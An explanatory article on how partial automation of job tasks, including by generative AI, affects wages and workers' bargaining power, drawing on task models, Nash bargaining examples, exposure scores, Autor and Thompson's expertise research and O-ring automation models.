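# Partial automation of jobs and the bargaining power of workers

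## What does it mean to automate part of a job, and what gives a worker bargaining power?

Partial automation means using machines for some of the tasks in a job while people still do the rest. Technology has usually entered work this way. Cash machines took over much of the counting of banknotes, while bank tellers stayed on to deal with customers. Generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, is now doing something similar to office work. A worker's bargaining power is the ability to obtain pay above what the worker would get without a deal with this employer. Partial automation can raise or lower that power, and knowing how much more the worker produces is not enough to tell which. The standard economic models of automation leave out bargaining, so explaining the subject requires both a theory of how machines affect the demand for labour and a theory of how an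 employer and a worker divide what they produce together.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

In an ordinary week, an accountant at a small practice reconciles bank accounts, prepares tax returns, chases missing receipts, decides how to book an odd transaction and calls clients. Each of these is a task, a unit of work activity. Together they form a task bundle, the set of tasks that one worker performs as a job. If the practice buys software that reconciles the accounts, it has automated part of her job.

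Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could perform or speed up. If AI could perform or speed up two of the accountant's five tasks, her job's exposure is 40 percent, whether or not her employer has bought AI software.

Technology can speed up a task or perform it. An accountant with a better spreadsheet still reconciles the accounts herself, only faster, while software that reconciles them without her removes the task from her job. Economists call the first a change at the intensive margin and the second a change at the extensive margin, and the theory of automation is mostly about the second.

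### The task model

The modern version starts with Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, who asked what computers actually do. Their answer was that computers carry out routine tasks, meaning tasks that a programmer can write down as explicit rules. Bookkeeping arithmetic qualified. Persuading someone, or solving a new kind of problem, did not. In their model output is

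Q = (L_R + C)^(1−a) × L_N^a

where L_R is human labour in routine tasks, C is computer capital, L_N is human labour in nonroutine tasks, and a is a number between 0 and 1. The plus sign makes computers perfect substitutes for people in routine work. The multiplication makes routine work, whoever or whatever does it, an aid to nonroutine work.

If computing gets cheaper, the wage for routine work falls one for one with its price, because firms will not pay a person more for routine work than the equivalent computing costs. Firms want more routine work at the lower price and buy all of the increase as computing. People who are relatively good at nonroutine tasks move into them, since they now pay more relative to routine work.

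Autor and colleagues checked this against US government descriptions of occupations, combined with census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. Routine work declined from the 1970s, while nonroutine analytic and interactive work grew. They estimated that the model could explain 60 percent of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that contribution came from changes in tasks within occupations whose titles had stayed the same.

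The line between routine and nonroutine tasks has since moved. In 2003, reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque was given as an example of a nonroutine task. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI and jobs* that AI systems can now follow implicit rules learned from data, so nobody has to write the rules down first. The 2003 list of automatable tasks is out of date, but the logic of assigning each task to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine, still applies.

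Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo turned that logic into the model most economists now use. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, line up all the tasks needed to make a product and put a threshold on the line. Capital does the tasks below it and people do the tasks above it. Automation moves the threshold up. To see what this does to workers as a group, they use an identity:

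wage bill = value added × labour's share of value added

Automation lowers labour's share of value added because capital takes over tasks that people used to do (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, which increases value added and with it the demand for labour in the tasks that people keep (the productivity effect).

Automation can raise or lower an industry's total wage bill, depending on how much value added grows. Suppose an industry has value added of 100 and labour's share is 60 percent, so its wage bill is 60. Automation then displaces some labour, cutting the share to 50 percent. For that same displacement, the wage bill falls to 55 if value added rises to 110, but rises to 62.5 if value added rises to 125.

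Mediocre machines are therefore the worrying ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are good enough for a firm to replace people, but not enough better or cheaper to increase output much. They give automated customer service as an example. The price of labour matters too, because a firm saves much more by replacing scarce, expensive workers than by replacing cheap ones.

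The wage bill combines pay and employment, so it does not show what happens to wages alone. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023), a review of this literature, finds that automation cuts the real wages of the workers it displaces only if both the cost savings are small and the workers cannot easily move to other tasks. If they can move easily, the loss spreads across everyone who competes for the same work, and the productivity gain outweighs it. If the savings are large, output growth raises even the displaced workers' pay.

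The creation of new tasks for people also raises labour demand, which counteracts displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the United States between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced labour demand by about 0.48 percent a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.7 percent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.35 percent. These figures depend partly on the method, which infers both effects from changes in each industry's labour share that factor prices cannot explain, and so also includes the effects of anything else that changed the labour share.

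*Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It divides US workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and place of birth. Between 1980 and 2016, wages in a group that lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation fell by 12 percent relative to other groups. This comparison cannot capture productivity gains that raise everyone's wages, so the 12 percent is not an estimate of how much poorer these workers became.

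Most of this work tracks tasks across whole groups of workers. *Partial Job Automation* (Mouton, 2025) instead models each job as a bundle of tasks and finds that displacement and augmentation have opposing effects within the same job. In the model, automation polarises the labour market in the short run, but wage inequality and job losses ease as capital gets cheaper.

### Adding the bargain

In the standard task model, neither the accountant nor her employer has any bargaining power. Restrepo states that every firm pays a given type of worker the same wage, with no rents and no monopsony power. A rent is pay above what the worker could earn in the next best job. Monopsony power is an employer's ability to hold pay down because workers cannot easily leave. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that baseline versions of the model assume full employment and no friction, so a displaced worker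 moves straight into other work, perhaps at lower pay.

Actual jobs are stickier than that. The accountant would need months to find a comparable post, and her employer would need months to find someone who knows the clients. Both lose something if they part, and this loss is what they have to bargain over. The usual formula for the result is

w = b + β(y − b − f)

Here w is the wage and y is what the accountant produces in the job, net of the cost of her tools. Her outside option, b, is what she would get if she and the firm failed to agree; suppose it is the pay in her next best job. The firm's outside option, f, is what it would earn without her, net of any replacement's pay, for instance by passing her clients to a colleague or a new hire. The quantity in brackets is the surplus, the value of the match minus both outside options. The worker's share of the surplus is β, which is between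 0 and 1.

The formula comes from John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, which picks the wage that maximises (w − b)^β × (y − w − f)^(1−β), the product of the two sides' gains from agreeing, weighted by β. Setting the derivative to zero gives the expression above.

Let β be 0.5 and b be 50, in thousands of dollars a year. At first the accountant produces 100, and the firm would get nothing without her. The surplus is 50 and she gets half of it, so her wage is 75. Then the firm buys software that reconciles accounts and writes the first draft of every tax return. She serves more clients, so y rises from 100 to 130.

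| Situation | Output y | Firm's outside option f | Surplus | Wage w | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 0 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| After, and she is hard to replace | 130 | 0 | 80 | 90 | 40 |
| After, and she is easier to replace | 130 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 70 |

In the last two rows the software and the output are the same, and the accountant's wage differs by 30. In the second row the clients stay only because of her, so the firm still gets nothing if she leaves. In the third, the software has made what remains of her job simple enough that a cheaper hire could keep most of the clients, and the firm could clear 60 without her. She is 30 percent more productive than before and earns 20 percent less. (Which of the two happens depends a good deal on whether the remaining tasks need expertise, meaning skill that only some workers have.)

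With β fixed, the change in the wage is β times the difference between the rise in y and the rise in f, plus (1 − β) times any change in b. The accountant therefore gains from the software only if it raises what she produces by more than it raises what the firm could earn without her. In this example, she breaks even at f = 30, where her wage is again 75. A credible threat to replace workers is enough to affect wages, even if the employer replaces no one.

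Suppose the market is perfectly competitive and every accountant like her earns m. Then b is m, and f is y − m, because the firm can hire an equally good accountant for m and keep the rest. The surplus is zero, so the wage is m whatever the value of β. The task model describes how automation across the whole economy changes m. For a worker with some surplus to share, that change affects her wage through b. If other practices buy the same software and need fewer accountants, b might fall to 40, and the wage in the third row would fall from 60 to 55.

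The formula separates three things that people often confuse. The worker's productivity is y. The scarcity of her skill acts through the outside options, because a scarce skill gives her good offers elsewhere (a high b) and makes her hard to replace (a low f). How much of the gain she can claim depends on all of these and on β. Kudoh (2025) observes in *Labor Economics B*, a set of university lecture notes, that "bargaining power" can mean either β or the outside option. The modeller chooses β, while the outside option comes from the situation. At least in this framework, automation affects bargaining power mostly through the outside options.

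Not all bargaining theory treats outside options the way this formula does. Under the outside option principle, the two sides split the whole output, and each side's outside option only sets a floor on its share. If neither side earns anything while they bargain, an even split of 130 gives each of them 65. That is more than the accountant's outside option of 50 and the firm's of 60, so her wage is 65 whether f is 0 or 60. Her wage starts to fall only when f passes 65.

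There is also evidence against the simple formula. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues studied four large reforms of unemployment benefits in Austria. A higher benefit makes unemployment less costly for the worker, so it should raise b and therefore wages. The standard Nash model implies that wages rise by 24 to 48 cents for each extra dollar of benefit. The researchers found a rise of less than one cent and could rule out more than three. Perhaps neither side thinks of unemployment as the alternative when they set pay, and a rival job offer would matter more. The reforms changed only the worker's side, so they do not test what happens when f rises. Still, the results are a good reason to trust the direction of the wage changes in the example more than their size.

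### What an exposure score measures

Claims that AI will affect some large percentage of jobs usually rest on exposure scores. The best known come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which used 19,265 task descriptions covering 1,016 occupations from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do at work. For each task, raters judged whether a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could cut the time needed by at least half with no loss of quality. A task was directly exposed if the model alone could save that much time, fell into a second category if this would take extra software built on top of the model, and was otherwise unexposed. Human annotators and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated the tasks separately.

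The estimates depend heavily on how much potential software counts. By the human ratings, the average occupation has 14 percent of its tasks exposed if only the language model counts, and 46 percent if all the potential software does too. Eloundou and colleagues give the software half weight and estimate that 80 percent of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19 percent have at least half. The version of *GPTs are GPTs* published in *Science* has the widest spread, from about 1.8 percent of jobs with more than half their tasks affected by the models alone to just over 46 percent once current and likely future software is included.

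The ratings have several problems. The annotators knew language models well but knew much less about most of the occupations. With the software at half weight, people and GPT-4 agreed on only about two thirds of the labels. The method also takes little account of how much each task matters to the job, so barbers came out as fairly exposed. And the ratings describe the AI of early 2023, while later models are far more capable. More recent work looks at how people use AI instead of relying on opinion. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus to Build Public Use Aggregate* (2025) describes studies that match real requests to Claude and ChatGPT with O\*NET's tasks and work activities.

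Even with better ratings, exposure would not predict pay. On the broadest measure, GPT-4 rated every task of accountants and auditors as exposed, meaning that tools could halve the time each task takes, but not that they could do the work without an accountant. Eloundou and colleagues say that their measure does not separate technology that helps workers from technology that displaces them. They also find that better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed, but this reflects who does which tasks today and does not imply that pay will rise or fall. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticize exposure measures for having no link to wages, prices, profits or the cost of adoption, and no agreed interpretation of a high score.

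An exposure score is at best a rough indication of how much y might rise, and it contains no information about f, b or β. The accountant who earns 90 after automation and the one who earns 60 have the same exposure score because they have the same tasks and software. To distinguish between them, a researcher would have to find out who else could do the rest of the job, and for how much.

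## Does it matter whether the easy or the expert tasks are automated?

Who else could do the rest of a job depends on which tasks the machine took. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson build their case for this on two kinds of clerk. In 1980 accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks kept stock records and computed prices. Both did a lot of routine work that computers were about to take over, so an exposure measure would have treated them much alike. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, used US census data to estimate what happened to them:

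| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Change | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | +175% | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks at the start of the period and about a third less at the end. Autor and Thompson attribute the reversal to the tasks each group lost. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic, leaving the discrepancies and judgement calls, which need training. Scanners and stock systems took over inventory clerks' tracking and pricing, leaving counting and shelving, which almost anyone can do.

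### The model

The argument depends on two assumptions. First, expertise is hierarchical, so tasks can be ranked from easy to hard, and a worker can do every task up to her own level and none above it. Second, each worker must do every task in her job that a machine does not do, so a clerk who can file but cannot resolve discrepancies produces nothing unless a machine resolves them.

The second assumption is the break with the task model, which assigns each task separately to whoever does it most cheaply. Autor and Thompson do not model why easy and hard tasks come bundled together, but they give a homely example. Nobody makes a profession of keeping travel receipts, yet only the traveller knows what each expense was for, so highly paid people do this chore themselves. (Firms can redraw the bundles, as the economist Joshua Gans has modelled, but here they stay fixed.)

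In the formal version, expertise runs from 0 to 1 and workers are spread evenly along it. A job at level φ contains expert tasks from 0 up to φ, plus some generic tasks, such as greeting customers, that everyone can do and no machine can. Machines do all the expert tasks up to a level I. A worker with expertise e can therefore hold the job if

max(e, I) ≥ φ

Each worker takes the best-paid job she can do. Workers with expertise above I take the hardest job they qualify for. The rest are spread across the jobs that no longer require expertise, which all pay the same generic wage.

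If I increases from 0.4 to 0.5, machines do all the expert tasks in a job at 0.45, which used to require expertise of at least 0.45. Only the generic tasks remain, so anyone can enter. Employment in the job jumps and pay drops to the generic wage. The people who already held the job are worse off, because no employer needs their expertise any more.

A job at 0.8 loses exactly the same tasks, those between 0.4 and 0.5, but they were among its easier ones. Its pay rises.

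### Why pay rises when the easy tasks go

Autor and Thompson say in their abstract that automating easy tasks raises wages but "reduces the set of qualified workers". Their formal model does not produce that reduction. The job at 0.8 requires expertise of 0.8 both before and after the change. In the model, workers must already be able to do the hardest task in their job, so nobody drops out. Employment in that job does not change, and falls only relative to employment in the jobs that have just opened up to everyone.

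The wage in a job that still needs expertise is

w = [(Y / L) × (1 − α) × (η / r)^(α(λ − 1))]^(1 / (λ − α(λ − 1)))

Y is the economy's total output, and L is the number of workers at that level of expertise. α is the share of the job's tasks that machines do, and η/r is how much machine work a dollar buys. λ measures how readily buyers switch between the products of different occupations, and the model assumes it is above 1.

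Automating easy tasks raises α and leaves L unchanged. The term (1 − α) shrinks, which is the displacement effect, and the term with η/r grows, which is the productivity effect. Autor and Thompson assume machines are productive enough for the productivity effect to outweigh the displacement effect, which rules out the "so-so technologies" that Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about. So the expert's raise comes from better machines, as it does in the ordinary task model. Her expertise doesn't become scarcer, but it keeps other people from entering the job and competing the gain away, which is what happens at 0.45.

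The model can't produce an actual fall in employment unless something is added to it. Autor and Thompson acknowledge in a footnote that the model is about the maximum expertise a job requires, while their data measure the average. Removing easy tasks raises the average but not the maximum. The average could still matter if workers differ in how well they do the hard tasks. A clerk who is slow at resolving discrepancies may be worth employing when that work takes up a tenth of her week, but not when it takes up most of it. This seems plausible for accounting clerks, but the model excludes it because any two workers who qualify for a job produce the same amount. Employers might also add harder tasks to the job, which would raise the maximum, but the model doesn't include new tasks.

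### Measuring expertise by vocabulary

To test the theory, Autor and Thompson used the wording of official job descriptions to measure the expertise in each task. Specialists coin short words for things that they deal with constantly and other people rarely encounter. For example, "elasticity" replaces a whole phrase when an economist is talking to someone who knows the word. The measure gives more weight to words that are rare and whose subject is predictable. "Pernicious" is rare but counts for less, because it might appear in a novel, a court ruling or a medical textbook.

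The score comes from an existing index of English words:

index = 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

Here U is the word's frequency in some 60,000 samples of school and college reading, adjusted for how widely the word spreads across subjects. "Color" has an index of 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, which means "luminance" is about a thousand times rarer. A word's expertise is 100 minus its index. Autor and Thompson average expertise over the words in a task and then over the tasks in an occupation. They also correct some scores with a list of 3,000 words that American fourth-graders know.

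The measure of expertise is crude. The physicist's task "Devises procedures for physical testing of materials" scores low because each of its words is fairly common. Managers' tasks are so vaguely worded ("improve efficiency") that among managers, higher measured expertise goes with lower pay. Dental assistants score well above computer scientists but earn less than half as much. The authors expect such errors to matter less in comparisons of the same occupation over time, because much of the error cancels out.

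Even so, the scores measure something employers pay for. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on expertise paid about 16 percent more in 1980 and 31 percent more in 2018, or roughly 14 and 17 percent more after controlling for education. The link is much weaker among workers in the same occupation. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), a set of lecture slides on the research, reports on 1,295 workers who described their own duties in a 2008 survey. Those who used more expert words earned only slightly more than others in their occupation with similar education and experience, and the difference was borderline statistically significant.

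Autor and Thompson next identified the tasks each occupation had lost and gained. The Labor Department's 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and its 2018 successor, O\*NET, describe the same tasks in different words, so the comparison used text embeddings. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers, and descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A 1977 task with no close enough match in 2018 counts as removed, and a 2018 task with no close enough match in 1977 counts as added. Autor and Thompson decided how close a match had to be after checking 600 proposed matches by hand.

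A removed task was not necessarily automated, though. One of the removed tasks is a hat seller's, "Fits hats on customer", which presumably disappeared because fashions changed. For file clerks, entering data on punched cards disappears and entering data into computer systems appears, but this could also be seen as the same task with new equipment.

### What happened in 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson compared these changes with pay and employment in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. The table shows their main estimates of the changes in pay and employment associated with more expertise and with more tasks. Each estimate holds the other factor constant and allows for differences between 12 broad groups of occupations.

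| Change in the occupation | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.75% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

The opposite signs in the top row are the main evidence for the theory. More tasks mean more work for the occupation, so pay and employment rise together, as they do when demand increases. More expertise looks like a cut in the supply of qualified people, with pay rising and employment falling. Both expertise estimates are statistically significant. For an increase of one standard deviation, the coefficients are 0.175 for pay (standard error 0.047) and −0.510 for employment (standard error 0.199). However, changes in expertise account for only about 4 percent of the variation in pay growth that the other variables leave unexplained.

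Pay also changes in the predicted direction whether expertise changes because tasks disappear (coefficient 0.147) or because new ones arrive (0.255). For employment, only the result for removed tasks is clear. The estimate for added tasks is too imprecise to rule out a zero or positive effect.

These are correlations, and some third factor might change both an occupation's tasks and its pay. Autor and Thompson address this by using only the tasks each job had in 1977. They had GPT-4.1 label the routine tasks, then calculated how each occupation's average expertise would change if all of those tasks were removed. Accounting clerks and payroll clerks, for example, earned similar wages in 1980, but removing routine tasks would raise the accounting clerks' average expertise by about two standard deviations and lower the payroll clerks' by about the same amount.

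This calculation predicts pay well: pay grew faster in occupations predicted to gain expertise and slower in those predicted to lose it. It does not predict employment until the researchers drop four occupations that nearly disappeared: telephone operators, office machine operators, lathe operators and textile machine operators. The coefficient then goes from −0.016 to −0.163 and becomes highly significant. They dropped these occupations because the model assumes every job keeps some tasks that machines cannot do, and these jobs apparently kept very few. But they chose the exclusions after looking at the data. The evidence that expertise affects pay is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it affects employment.

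### Did accounting clerks really become scarce?

The accounting clerks' figures might have arisen without a shortage of clerks. If firms need a limited amount of bookkeeping and software lets one clerk do the work of two, they will employ fewer clerks. Autor and Thompson concede that such saturated demand is a plausible alternative explanation. Their model rules it out by assuming that λ is above 1, which means that a more productive occupation always gains a larger share of the economy's output.

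A rough calculation partly supports the alternative. In the formal model, when an occupation loses only easy tasks, its headcount stays the same and its pay rises, so employers spend more on it in total. Multiplying the clerks' pay by their number gives about $21.2 million an hour in 1980 and $20.2 million in 2018, a fall of 5 percent. Over the same years, according to the Autor and Thompson slides, employment in other occupations grew by 49 percent and pay by 20 percent. Higher entry requirements could also have reduced the total, but the formal model does not include them.

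Saturated demand would not by itself raise anyone's pay, but it could raise average pay by changing who holds the job. If firms let the weaker clerks go and keep the stronger ones, who always earned more, average pay rises even if no individual clerk gets a raise. There are signs of such a shift. Across clerical and administrative jobs as a whole, the share of workers with a college degree was about 10 percent in 1980 and then rose by 3.4 percentage points a decade. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in the workforce from changes in what a given worker earns. Both seemed to contribute, but the estimates were too imprecise to say how much. The 39 percent is the rise in the occupation's average pay, so the pay of a clerk who stayed from 1980 to 2018 may have risen much less.

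The inventory clerks are better evidence for the theory. Demand for them surely grew, since online retailers were hiring many people to work in warehouses. Growing demand alone would have raised their pay, but their pay fell while employment nearly tripled. This means that many more people must have become able and willing to do the work at a given wage, or the job must have shifted towards people who would earn less in any job. A looser entry requirement would have both effects.

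Thompson's other example is taxi drivers. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, he said that satellite navigation had automated their knowledge of local streets, which lowered wages and brought in many more drivers. The slides show that taxi driver employment grew 249 percent from 1980 to 2018. Drivers' pay rose 16 percent, compared with 20 percent in other occupations, so it fell only in relative terms. Ride-hailing companies were also getting around taxi licensing in those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth in drivers was due to navigation.

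### From scarce skill to bargaining power

Nobody bargains in Autor and Thompson's model. As in the task model, every worker earns the going wage for her job and no rent. Her outside option is any easier job, so her pay can't fall below what she could earn in one.

Scarcity gives workers bargaining power when changing jobs and replacing people take time and money, as they did for the accountant. Her wage rose from 75 to 90 when the software made her more productive and she stayed hard to replace. Suppose the software made her more productive by taking over the easy tasks. Rival practices then compete for people who can do the hard ones, which raises her outside option from 50 to 60 and her wage from 90 to 95.

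If the software takes over the expert tasks instead, her firm and its rivals can all hire from a much larger pool. Her outside option falls and the firm's rises, as in the case where she ended up with 55. The figures are invented, but they illustrate that scarcity gives workers so much leverage because it both improves their alternatives and worsens their employer's.

A scarce skill still has to be one that other employers will pay for. A clerk who is the only person who understands her firm's home-made ledger would be hard to replace, but her knowledge is worth nothing to another employer. Even a widely useful skill may attract no rival offers if there is only one large employer nearby. High pay also draws people into training, so a shortage of skill lasts about as long as it takes to train more people, unless a licence or a professional body keeps them out. The model leaves this out because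 it holds the number of workers at each level of expertise fixed.

Also, only workers who keep the job gain this leverage. The number of accounting clerks fell by half a million between 1980 and 2018. A clerk who was good at filing but poor at reconciliations gained nothing when reconciliations became more valuable.

### When AI does the expert tasks

In the formal model, machines take over the easiest tasks first, although Autor and Thompson note that its general structure allows any order. A lot of older office software fit that pattern. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that AI can also learn tasks that experts perform well but cannot explain, so it may automate a job's hardest tasks while easier ones still need a person.

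The same AI tool can automate one worker's easy tasks and a colleague's expert tasks. A senior software engineer who has AI write standard code gets more time for design, but writing working code is the main skill a junior engineer offers. The essay predicts higher pay for seniors and lower pay for juniors, possibly with more junior jobs, as people who know what they want to build but cannot program enter the field. This prediction is useful because it can be tested. If pay and employment both fall for junior engineers, the more likely cause is that firms want fewer of them.

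Pay does not have to fall when AI takes expert tasks. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) models two opposing effects. Generative AI lets more people into an occupation, which makes its workers less scarce and pushes pay down, but it also makes the work more productive, which pushes pay up. The 2026 slides similarly list the effect of losing expert tasks on wages as flat or down.

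Workers' bargaining power also depends heavily on whether AI has removed the need for an expert. Suppose an AI system diagnoses patients, but someone must check each diagnosis, and only a person who could have made it can do so. The job then requires as much expertise as before, and the doctor works faster but is no easier to replace. If a nurse can safely rely on the system, the job requires less expertise. Field studies in which generative AI helped novices most are consistent with jobs coming to require less expertise. The doctor's bargaining power therefore depends more on how often the system errs, and who is liable when it does, than on how many of her tasks it can perform.

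Licensing law also matters. Autor and Thompson expect that AI diagnosis could lower doctors' pay and raise that of nurse practitioners, who often aren't allowed to make these diagnoses today. They also expect medical guilds to try to stop this. If the guilds succeed, doctors will keep their leverage even after their diagnostic skill stops being scarce, because licences will still be scarce.

Automation can also take over a job's expert tasks first and its easy tasks later. Amazon's inventory systems took much of the thinking out of warehouse work, and the company now plans to have robots do a large part of the physical work. Autor and Thompson suggest that the remaining jobs could become more technical, better paid and scarcer. Their formal model cannot show this, because it assumes that machines never do the generic tasks. That assumption guarantees that every occupation keeps some work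 for people, and it is the one most likely to fail if AI and robots keep improving. The nearest thing to evidence on what happens without it is the four occupations that the researchers dropped from their employment estimates. Telephone operators, for example, almost disappeared as an occupation instead of becoming scarce experts or a large, low-paid workforce.

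## Do workers gain when everything depends on the tasks machines cannot do?

When a machine takes over part of a job, the worker can spend the time saved on her remaining tasks and do them better. In jobs where one badly done task spoils the rest, this can make the whole product much more valuable, even if the machine is mediocre. But whether she earns more depends on who else could do the remaining tasks.

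### Tasks that multiply

The economist Michael Kremer worked out the production side in 1993. He named his theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring production function, output is the product of the qualities of all the tasks:

Y = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n

If any task has a quality of zero, so does the product. Small errors also compound. Someone who does each of ten tasks at 99 percent quality delivers about 90 percent of the value of perfect work, while someone at 95 percent delivers about 60 percent.

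When the contributions of different tasks multiply together, each task is worth more if the others go well. David Autor applied this idea to automation in 2015, in a passage quoted by *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research. He wrote that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, "this increases the value of the remaining human links". Those links are bottleneck tasks, which people still do and whose quality or speed limits the value of the whole product.

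Kremer was thinking of different workers doing different tasks. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) likewise calculates a firm's output by multiplying its workers' outputs together, so a good worker adds more alongside good colleagues. Applying the same idea within one person's job is newer.

### The focus mechanism

The economists Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model this kind of job in *O-Ring Automation*, and Imas sets out their model in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* A worker divides h hours among n tasks, and the quality of each task is her productivity, a, times the hours she spends on it. The firm can instead rent a machine, at a price of r, that does a task at a fixed quality θ and takes none of her time.

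The tasks all matter equally, so she splits her time evenly. Without machines, output is

Y_0 = (ah / n)^n

If machines do k of the tasks, she has the same hours for fewer tasks, and output is

Y_k = θ^k × (ah / (n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose there are four tasks, with a = h = 1 and θ = 1/4. The worker starts by giving each task a quarter of her time, so the machine is exactly as good as she is.

| Tasks automated | Her time on each remaining task | Output | Multiple of original output |
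|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/256 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/108 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/64 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/64 | 4 |
| 4 | none | 1/256 | 1 |

Automating two tasks quadruples output although the machines are no better than she was. All of the gain comes from the time she moves to the other two tasks, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism. The machines could even be worse than she was. Output rises as long as

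θ > (ah / n) × ((n − k) / n)^((n − k) / k)

With two of the four tasks automated, the threshold is 1/8, half of her original quality.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that twice the time produces twice the quality. That is plausible for some work. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and puts more care into strategy. But if a second hour on strategy adds nothing to the first, the focus mechanism has no effect. The lawyer could still take on more clients, but the service to each would be no better.

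Supervising machines also takes up some of the time they save. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) models AI as a coworker whose supervision uses the same limited time and attention as the worker's own tasks. If supervising the two machines takes a quarter of the day in the four-task example, output rises by a factor of 2.25 instead of 4.

Workers may spend the time that automation frees on tasks they enjoy. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, studies O-ring jobs in which an employer can pay for a minimum amount of each task but cannot stop workers from adding unpaid time to the ones they like. This gives the employer an extra reason to automate an enjoyable task, since otherwise the worker may spend too long on it. Because this extra time is unpaid, two jobs with identical payroll records can differ in hours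 worked and in the mix of tasks.

### Why firms automate in jumps

The value of automating one task depends on which other tasks the firm has already automated. Although the three machines in the table are identical, the first adds 1.4 times the original output, the second adds 1.6 times and the third adds nothing. A firm that judged each task separately would miss this dependence.

It can also make firms adopt several machines at once. Suppose the original output is worth $100,000 a year and each machine rents for $145,000 a year. One machine adds $137,000, so the firm would lose $8,000 by renting it. Two machines add $300,000 and cost $290,000, so the firm would gain $10,000 and should rent both or neither.

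Steady improvement in the technology can therefore change the job suddenly. At the same rent, the firm would use no machines if their quality was 0.24 and two if it was 0.25.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, also find that automation can come in jumps, but for a different reason. In their model, AI can do several consecutive steps while a person checks only the final output. Adding a step to this chain requires no more checking, although it makes failure more likely. Improvements in AI may have little effect until a longer chain becomes worthwhile, and then the firm hands over several steps at once.

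### Who gets the gain?

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation because the bottleneck tasks become more valuable. For that to happen, some of the extra value has to reach the worker. Imas makes the usual assumption that a worker's wage typically rises with her marginal product, the output that a little more of her work would add.

Marginal product alone can't determine the worker's pay here, so it has to depend on something else, such as competition between employers or a bargain with one of them. If she worked 1 percent longer in the original job, all four tasks would improve by 1 percent and output would rise by about 4 percent. Paying her at that rate for every hour would cost four times what she produces.

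The accountant's bargaining formula shows how much this matters. Her outside option is still 50, and she still gets half the surplus. The original output is again worth 100, but each machine now rents for only 50. With two machines, output is worth 400, or 300 after paying for them.

| Situation | Output net of machine rent | Firm's outside option | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation, hard to replace | 100 | 0 | 75 |
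| After, and still hard to replace | 300 | 0 | 175 |
| After, and many others can do the remaining tasks for 50 | 300 | 250 | 50 |

The last two rows have the same bottleneck. In both, the product is worthless unless somebody does the two human tasks. But if plenty of people can do them equally well for 50, the firm can replace her for 50 and keep 250. She produces three times as much as before and earns a third less. (A union can sometimes make workers hard to replace even when their tasks are easy.)

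Customers may also get part of the gain through lower prices. If they buy little more at those prices, the firm will need fewer workers, as may have happened with the accounting clerks.

A bottleneck task that many people can do may still pay well if some do it noticeably better than others. Suppose a worker is 10 percent more productive than her colleagues on every task. She produces 46 more than each of them before automation, and 84 more after two tasks are automated. A firm should be willing to pay up to that much more for her. Her percentage advantage shrinks from 46 to 21 percent because she does fewer of the tasks, but it applies to a much more valuable product. Such differences in skill could matter a great deal if the bottleneck is a negotiation, but there is little room to be better than anyone else at checking that a form has a signature.

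The number of workers matters across the whole economy as well. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, asks whether it is correct to equate bottlenecks with rising scarcity. In the slides' model of an economy that still needs people, the marginal product of workers in group g is

α_g × Y / l_g

where α_g is the share of bottlenecked tasks that the group does, Y is total output and l_g is the amount of labour the group supplies. If more computing power doubles output, their marginal product doubles. But if twice as many people do the same work, it falls by nearly half when α_g is 0.1. Those people might well come from tasks that machines have taken over. In *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, workers who move quickly into the remaining tasks weaken the bottleneck there.

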